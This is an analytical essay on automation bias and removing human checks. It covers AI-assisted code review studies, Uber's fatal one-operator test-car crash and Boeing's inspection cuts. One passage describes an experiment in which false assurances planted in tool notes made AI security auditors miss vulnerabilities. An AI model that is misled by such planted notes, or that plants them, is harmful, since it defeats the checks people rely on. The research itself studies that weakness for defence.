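Reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments were longer, but mostly because they included more minor points. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and the extra ones ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. Reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments. So the AI's review led reviewers to report more problems but didn't help them find more of the serious ones.

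Starting from ChatGPT's review also made the reviews more alike. Reviewers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371, although individual reviews covered about as much code in both groups. In one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them had mentioned, whereas three reviewers with ChatGPT's comments raised three such issues. A second human reviewer is valuable mainly for seeing what the first one missed, so a company gets less checking from paying for two reviewers if both start from the same AI comments.

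Even the perfect review saved no time, since people still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Reviews with AI help took longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers' confidence was also a poor guide to how many problems they had identified, since those who were shown every planted problem were hardly more confident than those who had found half.

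Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small to detect some effects. The programs were also short, and GPT-4 is far behind the agents in CRBugBench. With a tool that found 72% of the problems, reviewers could add nothing and still find more than these reviewers did alone. That would hide the loss of careful checking, as in the earlier example of a tool with 70% recall. The researchers recommend that people finish their own review before they see the AI's. Like cognitive forcing elsewhere, this loses the saving that AI review was meant to bring.

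Workplace evidence also suggests that AI review doesn't save time. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer to close on average. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who had adopted AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes. In its survey, 45% of developers frequently saw change authors leave AI comments unanswered. One developer recalled that an early review bot was so noisy that people ignored it, which is disuse rather than automation bias. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite research showing that many AI-written changes get no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing for those that do.

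### Suspicion of AI code, and its limits

Programmers may not be wary enough of AI to prevent over-reliance. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. The study did not measure how many bugs they found. Another experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), found that the code author's seniority biased reviewers' ratings but a label disclosing AI use did not.

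Both experiments concern trust in AI as an author, whereas a company that cuts testing staff is trusting AI as a checker. People may be wary of code written by AI without being wary of checks done by AI. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Questioning a passing test takes extra work because somebody first has to find out what the right answer is.

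Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, asked 116 developers in Bangladesh who use AI assistants how they check the results, and watched 14 developers at work. Of those surveyed, 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That last figure has no baseline for comparison, and most programmers have probably accepted code from a colleague that had the same problem.

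Developers who read AI-written code more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53) and were less inclined to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). Careful readers should notice more of the bugs they let through, which would weaken the first correlation, so the link may be stronger than it appears. But people who describe themselves as careful may also give a flattering account of their results, and Latif and colleagues draw no causal conclusions. Only about one in ten developers with up to seven years' experience read every line thoroughly, compared with about half of those with more. If this holds elsewhere, a company that cuts its most experienced developers to save money loses those most likely to read AI-written code thoroughly.

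Some researchers expect human reviewers to become supervisors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process in which AI agents do much of the work and people make decisions at set points, though it lists automation bias among the unsolved problems. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve ways a supervisor may rely too much on a "test agent", a program that writes, runs and updates tests with some independence. Six concern the agent's reasoning. A person may accept its choice of what to test, its method, its claim about what a test shows, its reasons, its evidence or the argument that connects them. The other six concern its work. A person may accept its summary of a test run or its expected results, or assume that another agent has completed a delegated task, that regenerated tests are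 as good as the old ones, that updated tests keep their original purpose, or that the agent will ask for help when it needs it.

Enoiu acknowledges that the list is not based on data, so it can serve as a checklist of things to look for but doesn't show how often they happen. Charoosaei and colleagues show that wrong expected results are a hazard, but they simulated a developer who accepts every test, and real developers may reject some. Assuming that an agent will ask for help can lead to omission errors, because the person sees no request and concludes that all is well. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also worry that people who no longer review code will lose the skill.

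### Whether a second AI is an independent check

If human reviewers lean on the AI, a company might have a second AI check the work of the first. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this by having an agent merge the reviews of three different models into one list. On their own, the models caught 46.6%, 47.8% and 49.0% of the bugs that people had found only after merging. If they had missed bugs independently, at least one of them would have caught about 86%:

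1 − (0.534 × 0.522 × 0.510) ≈ 0.86

The merged list caught 52.8%, at more than three times the cost of the best single model. Merging three reviews by the same model did about as well, at 53.6%. The merging may explain some of the shortfall, since the final lists averaged fewer than four findings and the agent may have discarded correct ones. But the models probably also tended to miss the same bugs, much as the separately written programs in earlier experiments had failures in common.

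Those models reviewed the code separately, but in many systems the second tool reads the output of the first. In Liu and Gao's experiment, AI auditors read notes from an analysis tool, and false assurances in those notes led them to miss vulnerabilities. The auditors judged pairs of functions, one with a known security hole and the other with the hole repaired. Some of the notes were true. In others, the researchers had inserted a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. Anyone who read the function could see that these notes were wrong. For instance, one assurance cited a line that only returned an error code.

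One DeepSeek model recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. On repaired functions, false alarms raised its correct verdicts from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. An assurance gave it no reason to look, and people treat a tool's silence in a similar way.

The model was able to refute 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim as a separate task. Telling an auditor to be wary did not work reliably. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but by only about seven on new functions, a gain that could have been chance. A separate verification step worked better, raising the same model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on functions the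 researchers had not used before. A second model gained six points, which could also have been chance.

Liu and Gao fabricated the false notes and tested models from four Chinese companies on isolated functions, so the size of the effect may differ for other tools. At least one of their models was unaffected by either kind of false note. But Yang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the American models they tested on real projects. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described its intended behaviour. In another, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

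Yang and colleagues also warn that the behaviour specified in test cases can mislead an AI reviewer. Suppose one AI wrote the code for the shop's discount, a second wrote the tests from that code and a third reviewed both. The third would see code that charges $100 for a $100 order and a test that passes because it expects $100. Unless someone had also given it the shop's discount rule, it would have no evidence that both were wrong.

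## Uber's change from two test-vehicle operators to one

In autumn 2017 Uber, the ride-hailing company, cut the number of operators in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one. On 18 March 2018 a test car with one operator struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had a few seconds to spot the problem, while developers in the code review experiment had most of an hour to look for problems.

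The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had the car's data, video of the operator and many of the company's records, but they were trying to explain one crash rather than compare one-operator and two-operator testing.

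### Two jobs and one tablet

The person in the driver's seat watched the road, with hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, ready to take over. The person in the passenger seat, the "event tagger", followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual that the car did or encountered. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes the pair as pilot and co-pilot, and adds that the co-pilot called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the base.

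Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after fitting the cars with a tablet that let an operator tag an event with one or two touches. The company told the NTSB that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs. It also said the merger was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2018), citing *The New York Times*, reported that Uber went ahead despite some employees' safety concerns. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

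The tablet only made it quicker to record events. It did not judge how well the car drove, so it was not an automated check. Uber's first reason therefore explains why the company no longer needed a separate tagger, but not why it no longer needed a second person who could see the road.

Uber merged the jobs because it wanted to spread its operators over more cars, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it dismissed any of them when it did so. At the time of the crash it had 254 operators and 40 cars in Tempe. If all the operators worked 40 hours a week, as the one in the crash did, they could have staffed every car with two people for about 18 hours a day. Breaks, briefings and training would reduce that a good deal, but Tempe still seems to have had enough operators to keep two in each of its existing cars.

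It is less clear whether managers trusted the software too much. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well", and called this automation complacency. Uber did not cite the software's performance among its reasons, and nothing else in the NTSB's report documents this motive.

Even a good record would have been weak support for the decision. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile crash route about 50,000 times, but always with somebody ready to take over. The record therefore shows how the software and the operators did together, and is little evidence of how the software would do with less supervision. It was also too short to rule out rare disasters. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the usual 95% limit). So 50,000 laps without a death are compatible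 with one death in every 17,000 laps, or every 190,000 miles.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing at night, under street lights, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
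| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, switching several times | Stationary or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software starts to suppress braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
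| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel, which switches off the automation |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

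Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than about 0.7 g, or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it used this delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently.

The NTSB found that the car alerted the operator only when that second was over, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the alert came at the start. The car would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would only slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

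The Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritise one command over a conflicting one. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran track tests with a dummy, the car also either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

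With these systems off and hard braking suppressed, the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. Uber's engineers distrusted the software's alarms too much to let it brake hard immediately, so this was not simple over-reliance on automation. They relied on a person to notice, without warning, the rare occasions when the software was wrong. The experiments on monitoring suggest that people are bad at this, especially when they have other work to do.

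### What the operator was doing

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash the car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On her previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

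A television show was streaming on the operator's account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not used it for 19 minutes. She looked down for the last time six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking.

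About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that the automation was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She responded to that alert but missed the later problem that the system didn't flag, which is the pattern of an omission error. Her three-second response also suggests that an alert at the start of the suppressed second would have come too late, because only 1.2 seconds remained before the crash.

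The NTSB concluded that the operator's long distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, though some researchers dispute the term. However, the agency reports her glances only for the crash trip. Video of her early laps might have shown whether she watched the road less as the car kept driving without trouble. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether automation made her less attentive or she would have watched television in any dull job.

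Uber could have checked on its operators, because each car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car.

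Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so the rate of phone use is unknown. The 18 offenders could have come from 20 checks, which would mean phone use was widespread, or from 2,000, which would mean it was fairly rare. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

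### Would a second operator have prevented the crash?

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of safety and gave the remaining operator more to do. It reasoned that a second person might have noticed a hazard and acted, and would have reminded the driver of her duties. It also found that the removal worsened the effects of Uber's poor oversight. But it did not find that a second operator would have prevented the crash, or list the removal in its statement of the probable cause and contributing factors.

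The extra workload seems to have played little part in the crash, since Vasquez was not tagging an event when the car approached Herzberg. The NTSB was right, though, that a lone operator must sometimes look away from the road to tag one.

A tagger might have seen Herzberg, though taggers had a laptop to look at. Suppose a tagger watched the road half of the time, whatever the driver was doing. Since Vasquez looked down 34% of the time, nobody would have been watching for

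0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17

or 17% of the time. That would halve the danger, but a tagger who saw Herzberg would still have had to warn Vasquez, who would have had to look up and brake, all in a few seconds. The laboratory evidence is discouraging too, since pairs in Skitka's simulator missed as many unannounced events as people working alone.

The better argument is that a second operator would have kept Vasquez off her phone. Uber encouraged operators to report one another's violations, and few people would stream a television show for a whole trip next to somebody who might report them. Supervisors usually watched the video only after a report, so removing the second operator, who was best placed to make one, also made the cameras less useful.

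This argument is not conclusive either. Uber was still merging the jobs for more than half of the period in which it caught the 18 operators, so some of them may have used their phones with a colleague in the car. Ian Bennett, a former Uber operator, said "it was easy to get complacent" when nothing had gone wrong for months, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He worked in Pittsburgh in 2016 and 2017, when Uber's cars mostly carried two people, so his attention may have faded with a partner beside him.

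Uber's video could have largely settled the question if someone had taken random samples from before and after the change and counted how often drivers looked away from the road. Neither Uber nor the NTSB reports having done this, and a single crash can't substitute for that comparison. The change probably made the crash more likely, mainly because it left Vasquez unobserved, but nobody knows by how much.

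### Cause, blame and the changes Uber made

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

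Green, writing at Visual Expert, agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis of why Vasquez stopped watching the road, and finds it astonishing that the agency then blamed her. He overstates his case in saying that the NTSB made Vasquez the sole probable cause without mentioning the contributing factors. But he has a point about emphasis, because a company that reads only the probable cause might conclude that it needs more disciplined operators. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, however, described the failures of both the operator and the driving system as "symptoms of a deeper problem", meaning Uber's safety culture (SiliconANGLE, 2019).

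In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, in 2020. Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

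Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. METRO Magazine reported that it also laid off about 100 operators in Pittsburgh and planned to replace them with about 55 "mission specialists". That December, Uber resumed testing on public roads with two specialists in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The specialist in the passenger seat did the tagging and was now explicitly required to monitor the road and the car along with the driver. The driver no longer had to tag anything and could spend at most four hours per shift at the wheel. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

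Uber also removed the one-second suppression of braking and changed the software to keep an object's history and allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. It moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on, which suggests that the original conflict could have been solved. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The NTSB said that the second operator and the new camera system together began to address the failures of oversight. Because Uber introduced both at the same time, the second operator's contribution could not be determined from its later record.

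## Boeing's removal of quality inspections

Boeing planned a far larger cut in checking than Uber's, and it had audit figures for some of the work involved. In late 2018 it told the International Association of Machinists (IAM), the union that represents its inspectors near Seattle, that it would eliminate thousands of quality checks. Gates reported in *Boeing revamps quality control* (January 2019) that the company intended to cut about 450 of its just over 3,000 inspector posts in 2019, and perhaps as many again in 2020. Boeing later restored many of the checks after the union and the US aviation regulator objected.

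### The plan and its tools

At Boeing, mechanics did the tens of thousands of jobs that go into assembling an aircraft, and inspectors checked the work and signed off on it. Inspectors measured drilled holes, tested the tightness of nuts, and looked for debris before anyone closed up a space. Under the new plan, mechanics would confirm much of their own work, and for some parts inspectors would check only one in every 100 or 1,000.

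Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, Boeing's vice president of quality, had spent more than 32 years in the car industry and took it as his model. Boeing redesigned some jobs to make mistakes harder, for example by changing some connectors so that an electrician could not join the wrong wires. It also gave mechanics new tools, including a thin electronic probe and a digital wrench. The probe measured the gaps between the 787's fuselage and the plates that lock it to the wing, at each of 120 bolts, and sent the measurements to the workshop that makes shims, the thin pieces that fill such gaps. The wrench signalled when a nut was tight enough and tracked whether the mechanic had tightened every nut in order.

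These tools were measuring instruments connected to a computer, not AI in today's sense. The wrench is the closest to an automated check, because it passes a nut without anyone's judgement. But it measures only tightness, so it can't detect a cracked part or a rag left behind a panel, which an inspector might notice.

Boeing says that after it introduced the gap probe, inspectors kept checking every aircraft until the data showed few defects, then switched to periodic checks. This is close to calibrated reliance, at least for that one job.

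Gonzalez-Beltran's general case for the plan was weaker. He said that Boeing's data showed inspections to be "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects, which is a poor reason to remove them. If inspectors catch 87% of defects, mechanics working without them would have to make 87% fewer defects just to keep the result the same. Boeing's own figures showed 20% fewer recorded defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017. The comparison is rough, because Boeing said it would remove checks only where defects were already rare, and other checks came later.

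He also argued that everybody had come to depend on a second person, and that mechanics would do better work if they were responsible for it. He may be partly right, since the pairs in Skitka's study did no better than people working alone. According to internal notes that Gates obtained, Boeing also wanted mechanics to stop having to wait for an inspector.

### The audit that failed

Boeing already had a sampling system called Process Monitoring. It randomly selected a small share of jobs in certain categories, and an auditor from outside the inspectors' department watched a mechanic do each one. As long as mechanics did enough of the sampled jobs correctly, Boeing could inspect less of that kind of work.

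Gates reports in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* that one category of work, "bond and ground", fell short of Boeing's standard in the last three months of 2018. In this work, mechanics connect an aircraft's components electrically so that static electricity or lightning can pass safely through the metal airframe. A badly grounded component could explode or start a fire if lightning reached it. Auditors watched 1,200 of 60,000 such jobs on the 747, 767 and 777. Mechanics did 93% of the audited jobs correctly, below the 95% Boeing required.

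A sample can fall short by bad luck, so it is worth checking whether this one did. The standard error, which measures how much such a percentage varies from sample to sample, is

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,200) ≈ 0.0074

or 0.74 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about 91.6% to 94.4%, and so excludes the required 95%. If mechanics had really been doing 95% of the jobs correctly, a result this poor would turn up in fewer than one audit in 500.

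If 7% of all 60,000 jobs were faulty, there were about 4,200 faulty jobs before any later checks, or between about 3,300 and 5,100 allowing for chance. At the production rates Gates gives, Boeing would have built about 20 of these aircraft in three months, so each would have had roughly 200 faulty jobs. Meeting the 95% standard would still have allowed 3,000. Boeing's spokesman, Paul Bergman, said the standard covered only this part of production and that later checks ensured every finished aircraft conformed fully to its design.

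The real figure may have been worse, because the mechanics presumably took more care than usual while the auditors watched them. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for this change in behavior.

Bergman also said that the system "worked as designed and does not indicate a failure", because it had found a shortcoming that Boeing could then correct. This is a fair defence of the sampling. The sample was large enough to detect a shortfall of two percentage points, and because of the result, Boeing had to have inspectors resume checking this work until ten aircraft in a row met the standard. If each model had to pass separately, that would take about 60 working days for the 777 and 400 for the slow-selling 747.

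But an audit of this kind measures how often mechanics make mistakes but misses most of the mistakes themselves. The auditors saw about 84 faulty jobs. Someone still had to find the other 4,100 or so, in aircraft moving down the line. Inspectors who checked every job and caught 87% of the faults would have found about 3,650.

Checking a smaller share of parts also means finding faults later. Boeing audited one bonding job in 50. Suppose an inspector instead checks one part in 1,000, and 1% of the parts are faulty. On average, she will find her first faulty part on her hundredth check, after 100,000 parts have passed, 1,000 of them faulty.

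If a sample audit failed, Boeing would also need enough inspectors to return to full inspection. It planned to cut up to 30% of its inspectors, and the more it cut, the harder that return would be.

### Fewer defects or less detection

Bergman said that Boeing was dropping inspections only where a process was "stable", meaning that few defects were found. But the number of defects found depends on how hard people look for them as well as on how well mechanics work. One inspector told Gates that the figures showed better quality "only because the defects aren't being identified". If so, removing some inspections could lower the number of defects recorded, and the lower count would then justify removing more inspections.

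The count can also fall if inspectors find defects but don't write them down. The union accused managers of pressing inspectors to have faults fixed without recording them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, confirmed one such complaint: workers at Everett had reworked wire bundles after inspectors accepted them, and had left no record. The FAA had confirmed a similar complaint before. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases. Even if an unrecorded repair leaves the aircraft sound, it removes the evidence that the inspection was useful.

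The 20% fall in recorded defects is weak evidence of better work unless it is adjusted for the change in inspection. *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024) reports that, by the union's count, Boeing removed 3,200 of the 14,300 inspections (22%) on each 737 MAX, its newest narrow-body airliner, between 2017 and 2019. If every inspection found the same number of defects, this would lower the recorded total by 22% even if mechanics worked exactly as before. The cuts may not explain the fall, because the two figures cover different periods and different ranges of aircraft, and Boeing said it chose inspections that found little.

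In a hypothetical example, mechanics introduce 1,000 defects into each aircraft in the first year, and inspectors record 80% of them. In the second year, the number of recorded defects falls by 20%. This could be because mechanics introduced fewer defects or because the company removed a fifth of the inspections.

| Invented figures, per aircraft | Defects made | Recorded by inspectors | Missed | Found by a second team | Of these, already recorded |
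|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 750 | 600 |
| Second year, better work | 800 | 640 | 160 | 600 | 480 |
| Second year, fewer inspections | 1,000 | 640 | 360 | 750 | 480 |

Managers normally see only the recorded defects, which number 640 in both versions of the second year. To find out more, they could have a second team examine a random sample of aircraft before anyone makes repairs, without seeing the first team's records. The share of the second team's finds that the inspectors had already recorded is an estimate of the inspectors' recall. It is 480 / 600, or 80%, if the work has improved, and 480 / 750, or 64%, if the company has merely inspected less. Dividing the recorded defects by the recall then gives the number that mechanics made:

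640 / 0.80 = 800

640 / 0.64 = 1,000

This assumes that the two teams find defects independently. If both tend to find the easy ones, the estimate of recall will be too high and the estimate of defects too low. A cheaper but slower and less complete method is to count the faults found later, at final checks or by the airlines. In the example, these fall from 200 to 160 if mechanics are working better, but rise to 360 if inspectors are checking less.

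Boeing could have published figures like these alongside its falling defect count. Jon Holden, the president of the union's Seattle-area district, said that Boeing had shown the union no studies that justified removing inspections. Holden was negotiating over his members' jobs, which gave him a reason to be sceptical, but it was reasonable to ask for such studies. One inspector told Gates that he would have expected more defects, because many experienced mechanics had recently left and Boeing had replaced them with beginners. Any organisation that counts only what its checkers report can be misled in this way, and Google later had a similar measurement problem with an AI model.

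### How Boeing came to reverse the cuts

The FAA had objected to removing inspections well before the plan became public. *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), a memorandum by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes letters that the agency sent to Gonzalez-Beltran in November 2017. In one, the FAA told him that Boeing could not replace inspections with "verifications", which use data and analytical tools to show indirectly that work meets the design. Boeing promised in January 2018 to revise its documents. A year later Gonzalez-Beltran told Gates that the FAA endorsed the new approach, but the agency's spokesman said only that the inspection requirements had not changed and that the FAA would monitor Boeing's progress.

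In April 2019 Boeing agreed to let a union committee review the changes, and to restore any inspection if the committee could show that removing it had harmed quality. The committee could also go directly to the FAA. In the second half of 2020 its members filed four complaints about ten cases in which Boeing had replaced inspections with mechanics' own signatures or with random sampling. According to Tully, the FAA ruled in May 2021 that Boeing had broken its rules in every case.

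The FAA's letter, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published, criticised both Boeing's decisions and how it had made them. The agency found no process for determining when Boeing could justify removing a mandatory inspection. It also found that Boeing had given inspection authority to mechanics who lacked the right training or certification. The FAA said that inspectors could not accept functional tests, which check that a system such as the flaps works, from documents alone, because they could not know whether the recorded results were accurate without seeing the test. The same difficulty arises with any tool that mechanics operate themselves, because a complete digital record may still describe the wrong bolt.

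This ruling settled whether Boeing had followed the rules, but not whether the cuts had made aircraft worse. One FAA official later told accident investigators that the cuts "could have been impactful" for safety or quality, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Another said that the newly assigned inspectors were less skilled than those they replaced. These are informed opinions, but neither official gave a count of defects that escaped inspection before and after the cuts.

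In 2020, Boeing began finding gaps in its 787 fuselages that were outside specification, and deliveries almost stopped until August 2022. Boeing had already ended inspectors' in-person checks on most shimming, the filling of such gaps, and the timing suggests a possible link. But nobody has published an analysis showing that the missing inspections let the gaps through, and inspectors might also have missed a fault in how Boeing measured or filled the gaps.

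Boeing restored many of the checks. The IAM says these included inspections of thousands of close-tolerance holes, which mechanics must drill very precisely, and that Boeing recalled many laid-off inspectors to do the work. It adds that mechanics had often not known that Boeing had removed an inspection, and had no training in what the removal meant for them. If so, some mechanics kept relying on a second check that no longer existed. This may be worse than knowing there is no second check, since a mechanic who knows can take extra care.

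Elizabeth Lund, who later ran quality for Boeing's commercial aircraft, told investigators "we have undone it", and said she did not think the company had properly examined the risks. Her statement and the FAA's letter suggest that Boeing removed inspections faster than its evidence justified. It is less clear that automation bias was the reason. Managers also trusted mechanics, redesigned jobs and samples, not only tools. Boeing has not published the tools' accuracy, so outsiders cannot judge whether it trusted them too much.

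It is also unclear how many inspectors lost their jobs. In January 2024 Boeing said that it "did not reduce" the 900 posts and had reinstated any checks it had removed (Gates, 2024, *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*). The union said that inspectors had been recalled, which implies that some had been laid off. Senate staff wrote in September 2024 that Boeing had eliminated 900 inspectors, but the earlier memorandum they cited said only that Boeing had aimed to do so. Boeing also shrank its workforce after two fatal 737 MAX crashes and during the pandemic, so it may have laid off inspectors for reasons unrelated to the plan.

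Boeing (2024) said it had 20% more inspectors in its commercial aircraft division than in 2019, and Tully puts the new total at around 3,600. 737 production was lower than before the crashes, so the number of inspectors per aircraft had probably risen by more than 20%. These figures don't show how many faults the inspectors caught, because new inspectors may catch fewer than experienced ones.

The reversal was incomplete. An anonymous whistleblower told the Senate staff that some processes still had no quality inspection. The FAA said Boeing had finished the corrections the agency required, and that Boeing's quality department now has to assess the risk before it assigns an inspection to mechanics. The agency took no action over aircraft already in service that mechanics had inspected during assembly. In June 2024, Boeing revised its rules to let inspectors rely on data, including electrical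 bonding measurements, collected by mechanics or special equipment, and the FAA approved the change. Part of the 2018 plan therefore survives, but an inspector still makes the final decision.

### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines need an extra exit. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that the four bolts that should have kept the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

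The fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, with the plug's bolts in place but five faulty rivets beside it. On 18 September 2023 somebody opened the plug so that workers could reach the rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for an inspector to check them, but nobody created one. The next day somebody closed the plug without the bolts, when none of the workers authorised to close it was on duty. The NTSB could not establish who opened or closed the plug.

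On 20 September an inspector gave final approval to the work plan that covered the rivet repair. She told investigators that this meant confirming her colleagues had signed off every step, and that it did not involve looking at the aircraft. This resembles an omission error, although no automated check was involved. The records showed no unfinished work, but they listed only work that somebody had entered.

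The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process. It also blamed the FAA's ineffective oversight. None of the report's 35 findings mentions the inspection cuts of 2018 and 2019.

A direct link between the inspection cuts and the missing bolts is doubtful. Boeing still required the inspection that would have caught the missing bolts, but it did not take place because there was no record to trigger it. Another 900 inspectors would not have been told to inspect the plug either, though one of them might have noticed the empty bolt holes by chance. The union pointed to a work plan for installing insulation blankets, which cover the inside of the plug. The plan let manufacturing staff, rather than inspectors, confirm that the aircraft matched its design. The NTSB's findings did not address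 this argument.

The NTSB put more weight on inexperience. Only one member of the door team was proficient with door plugs, and he was on leave when somebody opened this one. The other four team members investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none had opened a plug. The instructions on removals ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had hired many people with no manufacturing experience, and the board criticised it for never assessing the risks of doing so.

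The workforce's experience bears on the 2018 plan even if the cuts did not cause the accident. Letting mechanics approve their own work is safest when they are experienced, and Boeing tried this shortly before losing many of its veterans. A Boeing vice president estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25% and 30% over a decade.

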